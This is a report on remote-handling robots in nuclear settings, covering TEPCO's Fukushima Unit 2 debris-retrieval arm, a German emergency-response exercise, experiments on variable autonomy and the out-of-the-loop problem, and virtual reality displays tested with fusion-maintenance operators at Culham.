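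The next day the crew drew the device back into the enclosure. TEPCO's *Status of investigation into camera malfunctions during trial fuel debris retrieval* (2024) reports that they inspected the cameras there and found no damage. They left the power on for three days, in the hope that the cameras would recover where the radiation was weaker, then switched them off and on again. On 4 October they applied a higher voltage than usual. None of these attempts restored the picture.

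TEPCO's *Replacing the Cameras for the Unit 2 Fuel Debris Trial Retrieval* (2024) gives "one of the probable causes" of the failure: high radiation may have left the cameras short of the voltage they need, so that they shut down temporarily. This is consistent with where the failures occurred, since the two cameras that failed were at the tip, which goes deepest into the containment. It is less consistent with the cameras' failure to recover. A temporary shutdown should have ended during those days in the enclosure, so either the damage was permanent or the explanation is incomplete.

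### Four layers of gloves

TEPCO decided to replace the cameras by hand through a hatch in the side of the enclosure. The crew first tried the job on mock-ups at Mitsubishi's Kobe factory and at JAEA's test centre in Naraha, south of the plant. They wanted to know whether a person could reach the cameras and do the work in cotton gloves under three layers of rubber gloves, with leather gloves added for connecting the cables. They also planned a small house against the side of the enclosure to contain contamination, with lights and a work table inside. Camera 1 is removable, so they planned to work on it outside the enclosure. Camera 2 is fixed to the arm, so they would have to reach in, cut its cable and connect a new one in place.

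Workers began replacing the two cameras on 16 October 2024 and finished by 18 October, and the remote operations room was receiving pictures again, according to TEPCO's *Completion of the replacement of cameras* (2024). The device went back in on 28 October, 41 days after the pictures had failed.

This repair was possible only because the telescopic device could still move after half its cameras failed and had a shielded box to return to. Quince, by contrast, could not come back once its cable broke. The workers at the hatch received a radiation dose during the repair, and worker exposure was one factor in the choice of method.

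TEPCO's *Recommencement of the Unit 2 Fuel Debris Trial Retrieval* (2024) records that on 30 October the operators took more than two and a half hours, from 9:57 to 12:33, to grasp a piece of debris measuring about 9 mm by 7 mm. Before it could leave the enclosure, they had to confirm that its dose rate was below 24 mSv an hour from 20 cm away. TEPCO's *Completion of fuel debris trial retrieval from Unit 2* (2024) reports that the piece passed on 6 November and that the team completed the retrieval the next day.

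TEPCO improved the device and took a second sample on 22 April 2025. The sample weighed about 0.187 g, according to *Decommissioning of Fukushima Daiichi NPS* (2025), from Japan's industry ministry (METI). Jiji Press gives the combined weight of the two samples as about 0.9 g, which implies that the first weighed about 0.7 g. Analysts found that the first sample was full of small voids and liable to break up.

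### A 22-metre arm that follows a program

Telesco could reach only a limited area, and people had to stand beside it. Its successor is a jointed arm about 22 m long, with 18 axes of movement and a weight of 4.6 tonnes. The research body IRID developed the arm, and its *The Project for Development of Technology for Detailed Investigation* (2026) traces the design to Veolia Nuclear Solutions in the United Kingdom, whose earlier arms do remote maintenance on fusion reactors. Construction began in autumn 2018, and the arm reached Japan in July 2021. It arrived at Fukushima Daiichi on 7 April 2026 after nearly five years of testing.

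The large arm travels folded in an enclosure 8.8 m long, along with a *dual-arm manipulator*, a pair of smaller robot arms that change tools and cameras and pack the samples. Operators in the remote operations room steer the manipulator by hand while watching camera pictures, which is plain teleoperation. The large arm instead follows movement programs. TEPCO's engineers moved it repeatedly through full-size copies of the opening and the pipes, and wrote the programs from the runs that worked. On the real job, an operator advances the arm through the program with a mouse while checking the joint angles, the speed and the program.

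The arm follows a program because it has a gap of only 10 to 20 mm inside the opening. On a straight reach of 10 m, an error of a tenth of a degree at the base shifts the far end by about 17 mm, enough to use up most or all of the gap. A person with a joystick would have to hold many joints to that precision at once, while a program that has already guided the arm through the copy of the opening can repeat the same angles every time.

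This is a limited form of supervised autonomy. As TEPCO describes the system, engineers made all the choices earlier at the mock-up, and the arm does not choose a route or steer around new obstacles. The program is therefore reliable only to the extent that the mock-up matches the reactor.

TEPCO's *２号機 PCV内部調査・試験的取り出し作業の状況* (2026), a Japanese status report, describes the tests at Naraha. The team passed the arm through the opening, cut obstacles beyond it, reached the areas above and below the pedestal's platform, measured how far the arm bends, and practised pulling it out by force. They also ran the whole job from start to finish, completing those runs in February 2025. Some parts had deteriorated with age, and a full overhaul followed. The arm reached the reactor more than seven years after construction began.

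During the real job the people in the remote operations room have four sources of information to hold against the program:

- **Camera pictures**, the only live view of the surroundings.
- **Joint readings**, which give the angle of each joint and therefore the shape of the arm. A long arm sags under its own weight, so the angles alone do not say exactly where the tip is, which is presumably why the engineers measured the bending.
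- **Motor current**, which rises when a motor has to work harder. TEPCO monitors it to catch wear early and bring the arm back before a joint fails. A sudden rise could also mean that the arm is pressing against something, without revealing what.
- **The digital model**, which the operators view in virtual reality.

### Cameras as consumables

After the camera failures of 2024, TEPCO re-examined the eight cameras on the new arm. Two are at the end of the arm, four are along its sides and underside and face forwards or backwards, and two are on the water-jet cutting tool. Engineers irradiated samples under conditions harsher than those in the containment and found that some did not withstand the dose the manufacturer had specified. TEPCO (2025) then reported the same shortfall in a test that reproduced site conditions, and spares were no longer available.

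For the positions that will receive the highest doses, the engineers therefore switched to cameras that TEPCO had already used in other work. TEPCO (2025) shows pictures from these cameras after cumulative doses of about 20, 40, 50 and 60 kilograys. The gray measures the energy that radiation deposits in a material. For gamma rays, 60 kilograys is roughly 60 million mSv, some 300 times the dose that most of Quince's parts survived in Koyanagi's tests.

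The new cameras met their specification, which is lower than the dose TEPCO expects on the job. Operators will watch the pictures for signs of decline and use the manipulator to replace cameras inside the enclosure as they wear out. In 2024, a person had to reach through a hatch to do this. The plan works best if the pictures fade gradually, but cameras 1 and 2 on the telescopic device worked in the weekend rehearsal and had no picture on the Tuesday, so supervisors cannot count on a warning.

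The change delayed the work because the brackets needed a new design, and the team had to check what operators could see from the new cameras and practise swapping them by remote control. In September 2025 TEPCO postponed the start until the 2026 financial year. TEPCO's *Progress Status and Future Challenges of the Mid-and-Long-Term Roadmap toward Decommissioning* (2025) describes the training that autumn and winter, which included practising an emergency withdrawal of the arm.

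### Bringing the arm back with every camera off

In one test at the mock-up, TEPCO confirmed that operators could bring the arm back into the enclosure with all of the arm's cameras out of action, using only the control program and the virtual reality model. TEPCO describes the test in a single sentence and does not report the number of runs or how close the arm came to the walls.

The result is plausible because the model combines the arm's live position with stored data about its surroundings. The position comes from joint sensors, which need no camera, light or clear air. On screen, an operator can view the arm from any side, including angles where no camera could be placed, and check its distance from a wall that its own cameras cannot see.

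But the model leaves out anything that has changed since its stored data were collected. If the arm cuts a rail and the loose end drops onto the platform an hour after the last scan, the model still shows an empty platform. The virtual arm would pass through the spot where the real one would hit the rail. The model wouldn't show that a cable had sprung loose, or that debris had crumbled when the gripper touched it, as the first sample suggests it easily could. It also can't show whether the gripper is holding anything.

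The order of the work makes this a real possibility. The arm has to cut away the control-rod rails, a hoisting fixture and some electrical conduits before the detailed three-dimensional scan of the pedestal can take place. So during the months when the operators change the scene most, the model is based largely on earlier surveys and on what the cameras add as the work proceeds.

An outdated model does the least harm during withdrawal, because the arm is retracing the path it has just taken and the walls of the opening do not move. An object could still fall behind the arm, or catch on it and be dragged along, and then the motor current would be the main live sign of trouble. Moving forward without pictures, towards debris that nobody has touched since the scan, would be much riskier, and TEPCO's procedure does not allow for it. If a camera failure prevents the operators from working precisely,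 they withdraw the arm and replace the camera.

The company treats the digital model as unproven, and one stated objective of the mission is to verify that a virtual environment can support fully remote work. The test at Naraha showed that the arm could come back through a copy of the opening. Researchers at Culham in England have separately studied whether operators notice more or tire less with such a display.

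### The brake on the third joint

The arm had its first serious fault at the reactor before it entered the containment. In the summer of 2026, TEPCO's operators were testing it from the remote operations room, with the valve shut, when the brake on the third joint would not release. The other joints were normal.

Each joint motor has a brake that holds the arm still when the power is off. A permanent magnet keeps a movable metal plate against a fixed one, so the motor cannot turn. To free the joint, the control system sends current to an electromagnet that cancels the permanent magnet's pull, and a spring draws the plate away. The design suits an arm weighing several tonnes because the arm locks in place during a power cut instead of dropping, but a brake that sticks also locks the joint.

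The engineers could not look inside the motor, so they worked inwards from the control panel, much as they had with the cameras. The control system was sending the release command, the cables had normal resistance and sound insulation, and the right voltage was present. The brake still held when they raised the voltage, which left a mechanical fault as the remaining possibility. They used the manipulator to investigate inside the enclosure, following it on the monitors, and applied vibration and other outside force to the motor in case a part had jammed, but it did not come free. By 30 July they had concluded that the motor needed replacing and were considering how to do it.

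Workers had fitted new joint drives during the overhaul at Naraha, and the drives had passed tests both individually and after assembly. TEPCO thinks it unlikely that transport to the plant loosened anything, though nobody had opened the unit to check. Monitoring the motor current might not have helped either, because the brake failed before the motor could turn and produce a trend.

The valve was shut and the arm was still in its box, so the fault only delayed the work. TEPCO's risk plan for similar failures inside the containment includes more drastic steps. Operators are to keep the arm straight whenever it has to stay inside, so that others can pull it out in an emergency. If the wand, which carries the tools, fails, they will cut it off, recover the rest of the arm and end the investigation. If the arm cannot be withdrawn, or the manipulator also stops working, they will consider cutting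 the arm. TEPCO also plans to reorganise teams and lengthen working days to reduce the total time the arm spends in the radiation.

### The arm goes in

On 2 October 2026 the operators opened the valve and inserted the arm at 10 a.m. They moved it about 1.2 m in, washed away deposits with high-pressure water, and shut the valve soon after 1 p.m., according to Jiji Press's Japanese report. The third joint was evidently working again, two months after TEPCO decided to replace its motor. The Yomiuri Shimbun (2026) reported that the arm's entry had been postponed four times before.

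TEPCO expects the whole job to take about half a year, including three to four months to clear obstacles and survey. On that timetable, the arm should still be clearing and surveying in early December 2026. The operators are due to try to retrieve a few grams of debris in early 2027.

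## A German emergency exercise and a laboratory test: how much work to leave to the robot

TEPCO's engineers had years to rehearse the movements of the 22-metre arm before it entered Unit 2. A nuclear emergency service has a couple of hours between the alarm and its departure, and may know little about the damage it will find. It cannot program the robot's movements in advance, so either a person steers the whole way or the robot does part of the work itself.

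Germany's nuclear emergency service, the Kerntechnische Hilfsdienst (KHG), was founded in 1977 by the country's nuclear operators, fuel companies and research centres. It keeps a team on call around the clock and trains about 140 people from service companies. Robotics researchers from the Universities of Birmingham and West Attica spent five days as trainee operators in a KHG exercise in Karlsruhe, which they describe in *Robot-Assisted Nuclear Disaster Response*. They took notes, photographs and videos but did not use a workload questionnaire, so their comments on strain are based on their own experience.

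### Two missions with the Telemax

KHG's robots have no autonomous functions, and operators controlled them remotely throughout the exercise. The main robot, the Telemax, has wheels, retractable flippers for rough ground, four cameras, and a six-jointed arm that can pick up any of five sampling probes. The operator watches a 10-inch screen and uses a touch panel to choose whether the controls move the wheels, the flippers, both, or the arm. S.H. disliked this kind of mode-switching on the PackBot, but the Telemax's version is tidier.

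KHG runs its robots from a control room on a truck, parked at a safe distance where the radio link is stable. Operators enter through an inflatable tent and an airlock, and a trailer filters their air. To extend the link, KHG can put a relay station on a heavy tracked robot indoors or raise a 34-metre mast outdoors. The crews at Fukushima had to improvise much of this.

A second, smaller robot on a tether followed the Telemax throughout and gave an outside view of it, as one PackBot did for another at Fukushima. KHG uses a second robot this way on every remote mission. Each robot had its own operator, so using one Telemax took two people.

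In the first mission, a warm-up, the trainees drove the Telemax out of a warehouse full of vehicles and into a poorly lit gazebo, where they had to stack six small wooden pieces into a slide and let a steel ball roll down it. They found this stressful, with a narrow view and delayed video.

The second mission was a mock accident in a closed room. The operator hooked a wire loop on the arm over the door handle, then had to move the arm and reverse the whole robot at the same time to let the door swing open. The robot needed its flippers to handle a steep ramp behind the door. Inside, the operator had to find an object the size of an AA battery, open a shielded container, put the object in and close the lid. The operator then had to do the same steps in reverse, including shutting the door.

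Three trainees carried out this mission, and a run took about 65 minutes on average. Two of them needed guidance from a team member, who was standing in the area for safety, to get the robot out. Nobody could stand there in a real accident, so the operator would have to rely on the second robot's camera, which was available the whole time but was not enough for these two trainees.

### What wore the operators out

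The trainees tired quickly, and as they did, they made more and more unnecessary movements with the arm and the robot and found errors hard to avoid. Following a model by the rescue-robotics researcher Robin Murphy, the researchers trace this to two kinds of demand that the operator faces at once. *Perceptual demands* come from having to understand the scene through narrow camera views, changing light and unsteady video. *Task demands* come from controlling the machine by hand, especially an arm with many joints.

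The distinction matters for design because better cameras, maps and displays reduce only the perceptual demands. An operator who can see the door perfectly still has to pull the handle and reverse the robot at the same time.

The exercise was probably a mild test of fatigue, since it involved no radiation or emergency. Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin (2019), in *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots*, describe the robot operators at the World Trade Center in 2001, who were short of sleep, had very little sensor information because of dust and poor light, and made mistakes. At Fukushima, operators drove robots for hours in protective suits after brief training. Choosing the right people might help a little, since Talha found that simple tests of spatial awareness may predict who will be good at steering a remote arm.

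### Why the responders distrusted autonomy

KHG's staff wanted above all a machine that would work on request and keep working day and night, with simple controls and few extras. The researchers found that emergency services were very cautious about new technology that nobody had systematically evaluated, especially autonomous functions. A software fault at an accident site is also hard to recover from, because nobody can go in to free the robot.

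Some robots at Fukushima had autonomous functions, but according to Chiou and colleagues the responders didn't trust them either and used only teleoperation. Such distrust is hard to overcome, because a function can't build up a track record if nobody uses it in the field. The exercise account suggests letting researchers bring their systems to exercises like KHG's, where a failure does little harm. The professional operators at KHG were open to autonomy if it was introduced gradually and a person stayed in control.

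Their caution is also justified because even automation that works well most of the time can leave a supervisor less able to cope when it stops working.

### The out-of-the-loop problem

In the hypothetical case of the gauge behind the shielding wall, steering by hand is tiring, but by the time the robot reaches the corner the operator knows which way it faces and where the tether lies. If the supervisor instead clicks on the gauge and the robot drives itself, ten trips might go perfectly, and the supervisor might start writing up readings during the drive. If the robot then stops halfway through the eleventh trip with an error message, the supervisor has to take over at the hardest moment of the trip, starting from a still picture of a pipe.

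Researchers call this the *out-of-the-loop problem*. The person has lost situation awareness while watching instead of acting, and must suddenly act again. Endsley, who defined situation awareness, wrote about the problem with Esin Kiris in 1995. *Design of automation for telerobots and the effect on performance* (Kaber et al., 2000), which she co-wrote, considers performance, situation awareness and workload together for robots run from a distance. It contrasts two ways to design automation. The traditional way starts from the technology, and would automate the whole gauge trip if the software could manage it. The alternative is to choose a *level of automation* based on the operator's abilities as well as the machine's. The supervisor might choose the route or approve each leg, which takes some effort but keeps them informed.

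In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* ("DOA" is degree of automation), Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues summarise a meta-analysis of 18 experiments on many kinds of automation. With more automation, people performed better and had less work as long as the automation functioned. When it failed, they lacked situation awareness and did worse than people who had less automation. The team named this the lumberjack effect, because the higher a tree is, the harder it falls. They acknowledge that the meta-analysis lacked studies of real operators in complex workplaces.

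In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) had licensed nuclear crews carry out realistic procedures in a full-scope power plant simulator, with a computer system that gave them different amounts of support. Situation awareness rose with more automation, although it had been predicted to fall, and the expected effects on workload and on handling failures did not appear.

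Wickens and colleagues reply that this was not a fair test. A valve in the simulated plant failed, while the computer support kept working. The measure of situation awareness asked crews which readings were important, which a trained operator can know without knowing their current values. With only eight crews in each condition, the study could have missed a real difference. The crews' own ratings did show the out-of-the-loop pattern.

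The objection about the valve seems the strongest for remote robots, because the supervisor of the gauge trip has to take over when the automation fails. The finding is still useful, because reliable automated driving may well help a supervisor deal with trouble elsewhere, such as a leak that appears during the trip. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, go further and doubt that the framework of levels helps designers of highly automated systems. Wickens and colleagues accept that the evidence from complex settings remains ambiguous.

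In *The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure* (2025), participants in a simulated air traffic control task had two aids, a more automated one and a simpler one that only highlighted aircraft that might come into conflict. When the highlighting stayed reliable, it could help people notice that the more automated aid had failed. When both failed, people were worse at noticing, apparently because they had let the highlighting direct their attention. A robot's collision warning and its automatic driving often depend on the same laser scanner, so they too could fail together.

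The out-of-the-loop problem also arises outside control rooms. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) applies it to programmers who review code written by AI agents, though some of the evidence comes from the programmers' own reports.

### Variable autonomy as a reply

Variable autonomy is meant to keep the benefit of automation while keeping the supervisor in the loop. The KHG account recommends it. The robot could drive itself across a safe area while the operator reports to the team, and the operator could take back the controls for a delicate movement. Manolis Chiou and Rustam Stolkin of Birmingham, who co-wrote the account, also ran the experiments below, so the recommendation and much of its support come from one laboratory.

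Their robots had two modes. In teleoperation, the operator drove with a joystick or joypad. In autonomy, the operator clicked on a destination on a map, and the robot planned the route and drove there. The experiments compared different rules about who may switch between the two:

- **Human initiative.** Only the operator can switch, at any time, by pressing a button.
- **Mixed initiative.** Either the operator or the control software can switch.
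- **Robot initiative.** Only the software can switch.

To decide when to switch, the software compares the robot's actual speed with an ideal speed. Chiou and colleagues had a route planner calculate this ideal, which is how fast the robot would be moving towards its destination if nothing unexpected were in the way. Because robots often slow down for a moment, the software keeps a running average of the shortfall, in which the latest value counts for 6% and the previous average for 94%. The researchers set the threshold for switching at 0.07 metres per second by replaying trips from an earlier study and looking for the value that best matched the moments when people had chosen to switch.

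The software caps the shortfall at 0.1 metres per second, the value for a stationary robot. If the running average starts at zero when a robot stops, it passes the threshold at the twentieth update, so a brief pause does not trigger a switch. Even so, the first version switched far too often in a pilot test. The final version uses overlapping ranges instead of a single cut-off, and it never switches while the robot is reversing, since the driver is then probably getting out of a tight spot. The software can switch in either direction, so it may hand a struggling robot back to the operator.

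### Three experiments

In the first experiment, 16 people, mostly male students in their early twenties, drove a simulated robot through a maze and back. On one stretch the researchers added noise to the robot's laser scanner, which made its automatic driving worse. On another, the operators had to compare pairs of rotated shapes on cards, which distracted them from the driving.

In the second experiment, 12 people drove a real robot in a university building from another room. They took it to three search areas, where a toy meerkat represented a living victim and a teddy bear represented a dead one, and then marked victims, hazards and the route on a floor plan. A box that was not on the map narrowed one doorway, shiny surfaces interfered with the laser, and the Wi-Fi was weak in one office.

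*Learning effects in variable autonomy human-robot systems* (Chiou, Talha and Stolkin, 2023) reports the third, a simulated search. Twenty people each repeated the same mission five times, ten of them under human initiative and ten under mixed initiative.

| Experiment | Who could switch | Time (seconds) | NASA-TLX | Switches per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated robot, 16 people | Operator | 418.5 | 43.6 | 10.4 |
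| | Operator or software | 374.2 | 33.2 | 13.6 |
| | Software | 392.3 | 28.9 | 3.1 |
| Real robot, 12 people | Nobody (teleoperation) | 366.3 | 38.9 | – |
| | Operator | 327.9 | 25.9 | 9.1 |
| | Operator or software | 349.5 | 29.9 | 15.1 |
| Repeated simulated search, fifth run, 20 people | Operator | 280.1 | 31.0 | 3.0 |
| | Operator or software | 281.6 | 37.5 | 3.7 |

The clearest result comes from the real robot, where operators who could switch finished about 10% faster than in teleoperation and had a workload score a third lower. The researchers rotated the order of the conditions, so practice is unlikely to explain the difference. Accuracy on the floor plan, the closest any of the three experiments came to testing situation awareness, did not differ significantly between the conditions, but with 12 people a modest loss of accuracy could easily have gone unnoticed.

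It is much less clear that software should also be able to switch. In the first experiment this appeared to help a lot, and one participant said of the robot that "even if I completely neglect the robot, at least it will do something meaningful". But the human-initiative times came from the same people's trips seven months earlier, so everyone had already practised before trying the other two rules. The software also made only 1.3 of the 13.6 switches in a mixed-initiative run, on average. In the third experiment, which gave each group one rule and trained everyone to the same standard first, the groups were equally fast and the difference in workload was not significant. Chiou and colleagues conclude that practice had accounted for part of the earlier advantage.

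With the real robot, the software interfered with the operators' work. An operator would drive closer to a hazard sign to read it. The software was set only to reach the middle of the room, so it registered a shortfall and switched to autonomy, and the operator switched straight back. Operators described the software as intrusive at times. Trips took longer when it took over more often, although that may partly be because slower drivers triggered it more.

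In a reactor building, this conflict between operator and robot could be worse than either mode on its own. If the robot turns towards its programmed destination while the operator is easing it off a snagged tether, it may pull the tether tight. The researchers propose that the software try to predict what the operator intends, and that operators be able to refuse a switch in the middle of a manoeuvre.

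The best argument for mixed initiative is that software with the authority to act could drive the robot back to base if the link fails and the operator can no longer send commands. The experiments did not test this. Quince stopped when its cable broke, and it stayed on the third floor of Unit 2.

These experiments also do not show that variable autonomy solves the out-of-the-loop problem. None of them used freeze probes. In the third, participants knew that the laser would become noisy at some point, though not when, so they were more prepared for it than a supervisor would be on an eleventh uneventful trip. They were also still improving after five runs and more than an hour, and the expert who drove for comparison was faster. That expert used autonomy about 60% of the time, against almost 80% for the participants in their last run. This may mean that novices rely on the automation so much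 that it slows them down, but the comparison is with only one expert.

### What experiments since 2025 have repeated

The advantage of partial automation over teleoperation has held up best. *A human-in-the-loop Control Paradigm for Construction Robotics* (2026) compared the two on three tasks for a two-armed construction robot, including drilling. People who steered both arms by hand rarely succeeded. When the robot handled the parts that needed precision while the person identified the target and guided the coarse movements, the success rate rose and the work took less time. Fully automatic operation performed best, but this was in a calibrated laboratory under conditions the engineers had defined beforehand, and a damaged building offers neither.

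In *SAPS* (2026), people shared control of a robot with a pretrained model that could also run it alone. Fourteen people did this in simulation, and 13 of them also used a real robot. People and the model together succeeded more often than the model alone. People intervened for less than half of the task time, and less than they did in teleoperation.

The evidence on how to share control is still weak. Kalliokoski, Center and colleagues (2025), in *Sharing but Not Caring*, compared switching between manual and automatic driving with a blended method, in which the robot drives and the user nudges its path. In two studies of 20 people each, blending did not significantly reduce task load. Like the Birmingham result on who may switch, this suggests that having automation available matters more than the rule for sharing control, at least for simple driving.

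Newer studies take more care to separate the effect of assistance from the effect of practice. *Affective Shared Autonomy* (2026) assigned each of its 30 participants to a single form of assistance with a two-armed robot, because people who had already practised controlling the robot manually would improve anyway. Its hand controller also gives the operator a tactile cue when the robot intervenes, which might prevent some of the confusion over who is in control. None of this recent robot work used nuclear responders, and the Karlsruhe trainees, who did perform a responder's task, had no automation to try.

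## Virtual reality displays tested with operators at Culham

Software that drives part of the way does little to help an operator who cannot make out what the camera shows, a problem the trainees in Karlsruhe also had. Virtual reality is one proposed remedy, and researchers have tried it with trained operators at Culham in Oxfordshire. The UK Atomic Energy Authority (UKAEA) ran the Joint European Torus (JET), a ring-shaped fusion machine, there until December 2023. JET's crews have maintained the inside of the ring by remote control since 1998, using camera monitors and a computer model, and any new display has to improve on that practice.

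### Five people and a pair of arms

By 2024 nobody had been able to enter the ring for over 30 years, according to UKAEA's *Upgrades make JET's Remote Handling capabilities one of the most advanced*. *Remote Handling Operator Training at JET* (Collins, Wilkinson and Thomas, 2013) describes the two long jointed booms that reach in instead. One is 9.4 metres long and brings tools and parts. The other is 12.5 metres long and carries MASCOT, a pair of robot arms. The operator holds a matching pair of arms in the control room, and MASCOT copies their movements. Haptic feedback lets the operator feel the weight of a tile or the tightening of a bolt.

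MASCOT is entirely teleoperated. In *The Use of Virtual Reality for Preparation and Implementation*, Sanders and Rolfe (2002) explain that JET's engineers avoid complicated special-purpose machines and prefer proven hand tools, which MASCOT can hold much as a worker would. The booms are slightly more autonomous, because operators can record a movement and have the boom repeat it.

Each shift needs five people. One steers MASCOT, two run the booms, and an operations engineer and a deputy manage the job. The engineers write the procedures and learn enough about the booms and MASCOT to stand in on routine tasks. Three more people help part-time with loading and unloading. JET trained 19 people to cover two shifts a day, six days a week, in 2012.

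Good MASCOT operators are scarce, so any experiment with them will be small. Most people can run MASCOT safely under supervision after 22 hours of practice, but becoming fully experienced takes up to two years, and only about one trainee in three has the aptitude to become a primary operator.

### Sixteen camera angles and a live model

Nuclear Engineering International reported that the crew watches up to 16 camera angles and a bird's-eye view of a digital model. At JET, "virtual reality" has long meant this model, shown on ordinary monitors. Sanders and Rolfe describe two uses for it. During a job, readings from the booms and MASCOT move their copies in the model, and the model helps the crew aim the cameras and warns of collisions. Between jobs, staff disconnect the model from the machinery and use it to plan and rehearse.

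The operator can hide the top half of the ring and look down on the boom from above, which no camera can do. The display shows the boom's live position, but it draws the ring from the drawing office's design models, so the walls appear as designed. In 2002 the team was experimenting with scans that would correct the modelled walls to within a millimetre.

Boessenkool, Thomas and colleagues (2013), in *Task Analysis of Human-in-the-Loop Tele-Operated Maintenance*, studied logs and videos of the installation of 50 wall tiles to see where the time went. Each tile took between 11 and 63 minutes, with a median of 21. The operator with 33 months' experience averaged 18.9 minutes a tile, and the one with two months averaged 38.7.

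The cameras were good, and some were high-definition, but getting a useful view was often slow and sometimes impossible. During one installation, the part kept hitting something out of view. Operators needed a handheld camera and 66 minutes, as long as it takes to install three typical tiles, to find the cause, a leftover piece of weld on the vessel wall. A model built from design drawings would presumably not have shown the weld either.

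JET's three official operators named visual feedback as one of the most important factors in how well they worked, and were content with their existing natural force feedback. A later video analysis, *Where to improve in human-in-the-loop tele-operated maintenance* (Boessenkool, Thomas and colleagues, 2018), found that approaching a target and backing away from it took up more than half of the task time. Operators have to judge distances by eye during these movements, so a better view might save time.

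### Hiding information from a supervisor of nine robots

Another reason to redesign the display is that maintaining a large future fusion plant could cost too much if every pair of robot arms needed a crew as large as JET's. In *Exploring Effects of Information Filtering With a VR Interface for Multi-Robot Supervision*, Butters, Jonasson and Pawar (2021) therefore asked whether one person could supervise many robots if the display hid information that person did not need at the moment.

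The 26 participants wore virtual reality headsets and supervised nine simulated ground robots. Thirteen were professionals who worked with robots and had varying experience of MASCOT, seven were robotics students, and six were professionals from other fields. The robots had a simple form of supervised autonomy. The participant picked up a robot's target and put it down somewhere else, and the robot turned and drove there.

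In each trial the participant had four minutes to find three robots with flat batteries, send other robots to charge them, and have two objects inspected. Robots that strayed into a contaminated area had to go back to the start to be cleaned. Participants could change their size by moving their hands apart or together, to view the site from above or stand among the robots.

The display had four layers of information. Text labels gave each robot's number, task and battery percentage. Icons showed its type and a rough battery level, lines showed its planned path, and red patches marked contamination. Everyone tried five versions in random order:

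| Version | What it hid | How the participant changed it |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | Nothing | – |
| Slider | Some of the layers | A slider on the left hand |
| Filter by type | Layers that did not suit the participant's size | Growing or shrinking |
| Filter by distance | Information too far away | Growing or shrinking |
| Both filters | Both of these | Growing or shrinking |

With the filter by type, for example, a small participant saw the text labels of individual robots, and a giant saw the contaminated areas.

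Participants preferred the version without a filter. On a scale from 1 (best) to 5 (worst), its average rank was 2.2, against 3.3 for the slider and 3.4 for both filters together. They also ranked the versions that filtered by distance significantly worse than the others. The NASA-TLX ratings and the number of tasks completed did not differ significantly between versions.

When the filters hid information, participants needed extra actions to see it. To read a distant robot's label with both filters on, they had to shrink and then travel to the robot. One complained that with the distance filter "a quick survey wasn't possible". All nine who commented on this wanted to reach information in fewer actions. On a seven-point scale from very easy to very hard, participants rated finding information at 2.3 without a filter and 3.4 with both, although the overall test across the five versions fell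 just short of statistical significance.

The researchers treated the 130 sets of ratings as if each came from a different person. Comparing each person's five ratings with one another would have suited the design better and might have picked up smaller differences.

The task was also too easy to show how filtering could help. Sixteen of the 26 participants finished everything within the four minutes, and the researchers concede that nine robots with a few labels each did not overwhelm anybody. A supervisor with fifty robots, or with live sensor data from nine, might well want a filter. Even in this task, some participants liked parts of the idea, and one found that having to zoom in made the work more manageable.

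However, the experiment probably understates one danger of filtering. Participants knew that three robots had flat batteries and went looking for them. In a real plant, the supervisor may not know that anything is wrong, and the filter may hide the label that would alert them. A filter that always showed warnings, whatever their type or distance, would avoid this. Butters and colleagues suggest filtering by relevance to the task as a next step but did not test it.

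### A headset against a conventional screen

All five versions used a headset, so the 2021 study did not compare headsets with monitors. Stedman, Kocer and colleagues (2023) made that comparison in *Evaluating Immersive Teleoperation Interfaces*, with trained robot operators at RACE, UKAEA's robotics centre in Culham. The operators teleoperated a ground robot in simulated nuclear monitoring and decommissioning tasks, including checks for alpha radiation.

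The study had 18 participants, according to *Robot Path Planning for Nuclear Decommissioning Tasks in Complex Environments*, a set of slides by team member Pawar (2023). The published comparison of "VR operators" with "non-VR operators" suggests that each participant used only one of the two displays, in which case there were about nine in each group.

The headset display combined live video with a three-dimensional map that the software built as the robot moved, and laid the latest laser scanner points over the map. Compared with operators without headsets, the headset operators took longer and had fewer collisions. They also rated the map as more important, which implies that both groups had it.

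The slides give the direction of these differences but not their size. Whether fewer collisions justify the slower work depends on that size and on the site. An extra ten minutes matters little if it keeps a robot from getting stuck where nobody can reach it. The delay would matter more at JET, where the machine stands idle during maintenance. It is also unclear how the headset reduced collisions. It may have helped operators judge distances, or it may only have made them drive more slowly, which reduces collisions on any display.

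Operators rated the headset's physical demand significantly higher, and a wrist sensor recorded more arm movement. Neither Culham experiment tested an eight-hour shift in a headset, which could be much harder than a short trial.

The evidence on mental effort is weaker because the team has interpreted it in conflicting ways. Stedman and colleagues write that the physiological data suggested a lower mental workload with the headset. In slides, Pawar reports that *heart-rate variability*, the small variation in the time between heartbeats, was higher with the headset, and interprets this as a sign of greater physical and mental load.

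Heart-rate variability tends to fall when people concentrate hard, so the usual interpretation of a rise supports the published paper. But it also tends to fall with physical exertion, so a rise among people who were moving more is odd. Wrist-worn sensors are prone to errors when the arm moves, which may have affected the result. The finding of lower mental workload is therefore the least secure.

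The team measured situation awareness with SART, a questionnaire in which people rate their own awareness. Such ratings are a poor substitute for freeze probes, so the experiment cannot show which operators actually knew more about the robot's surroundings. Butters and colleagues cite some support for the headset from an earlier comparison, with no more than three robots, in which virtual reality improved situation awareness without increasing workload.

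### Choices the experiments did not separate

Stedman and colleagues replaced the screen with a virtual reality headset, which changed several design features at once, so their result cannot show which change mattered.

JET's crew of five has to combine separate camera pictures and a model. Walker, Gramopadhye and colleagues (2024) put live three-dimensional video, a cloud of scanned points and a virtual copy of the robot into one scene for a single headset. Other designers build a virtual control room inside the headset and show the usual windows there.

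When the camera picture appears inside the virtual scene, the operator doesn't have to match pictures to places. Butters and colleagues cite a drone experiment in which people did better with this arrangement than with existing systems that kept the picture separate. But a headset can cut the operator off from the rest of the crew, which matters in a room like JET's, where colleagues work from the same monitors.

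Live video is nearly current but shows only what the camera faces. A reconstructed map lets the operator look from anywhere, but the software needs time to build it. *Reality Fusion* (2024) warns that reconstruction can lag by several seconds, which makes it unsuitable when the operator must step in immediately. A robot moving at half a metre per second travels 1.5 metres in three seconds, so an operator relying on the map alone could see clear floor where the robot has already hit something.

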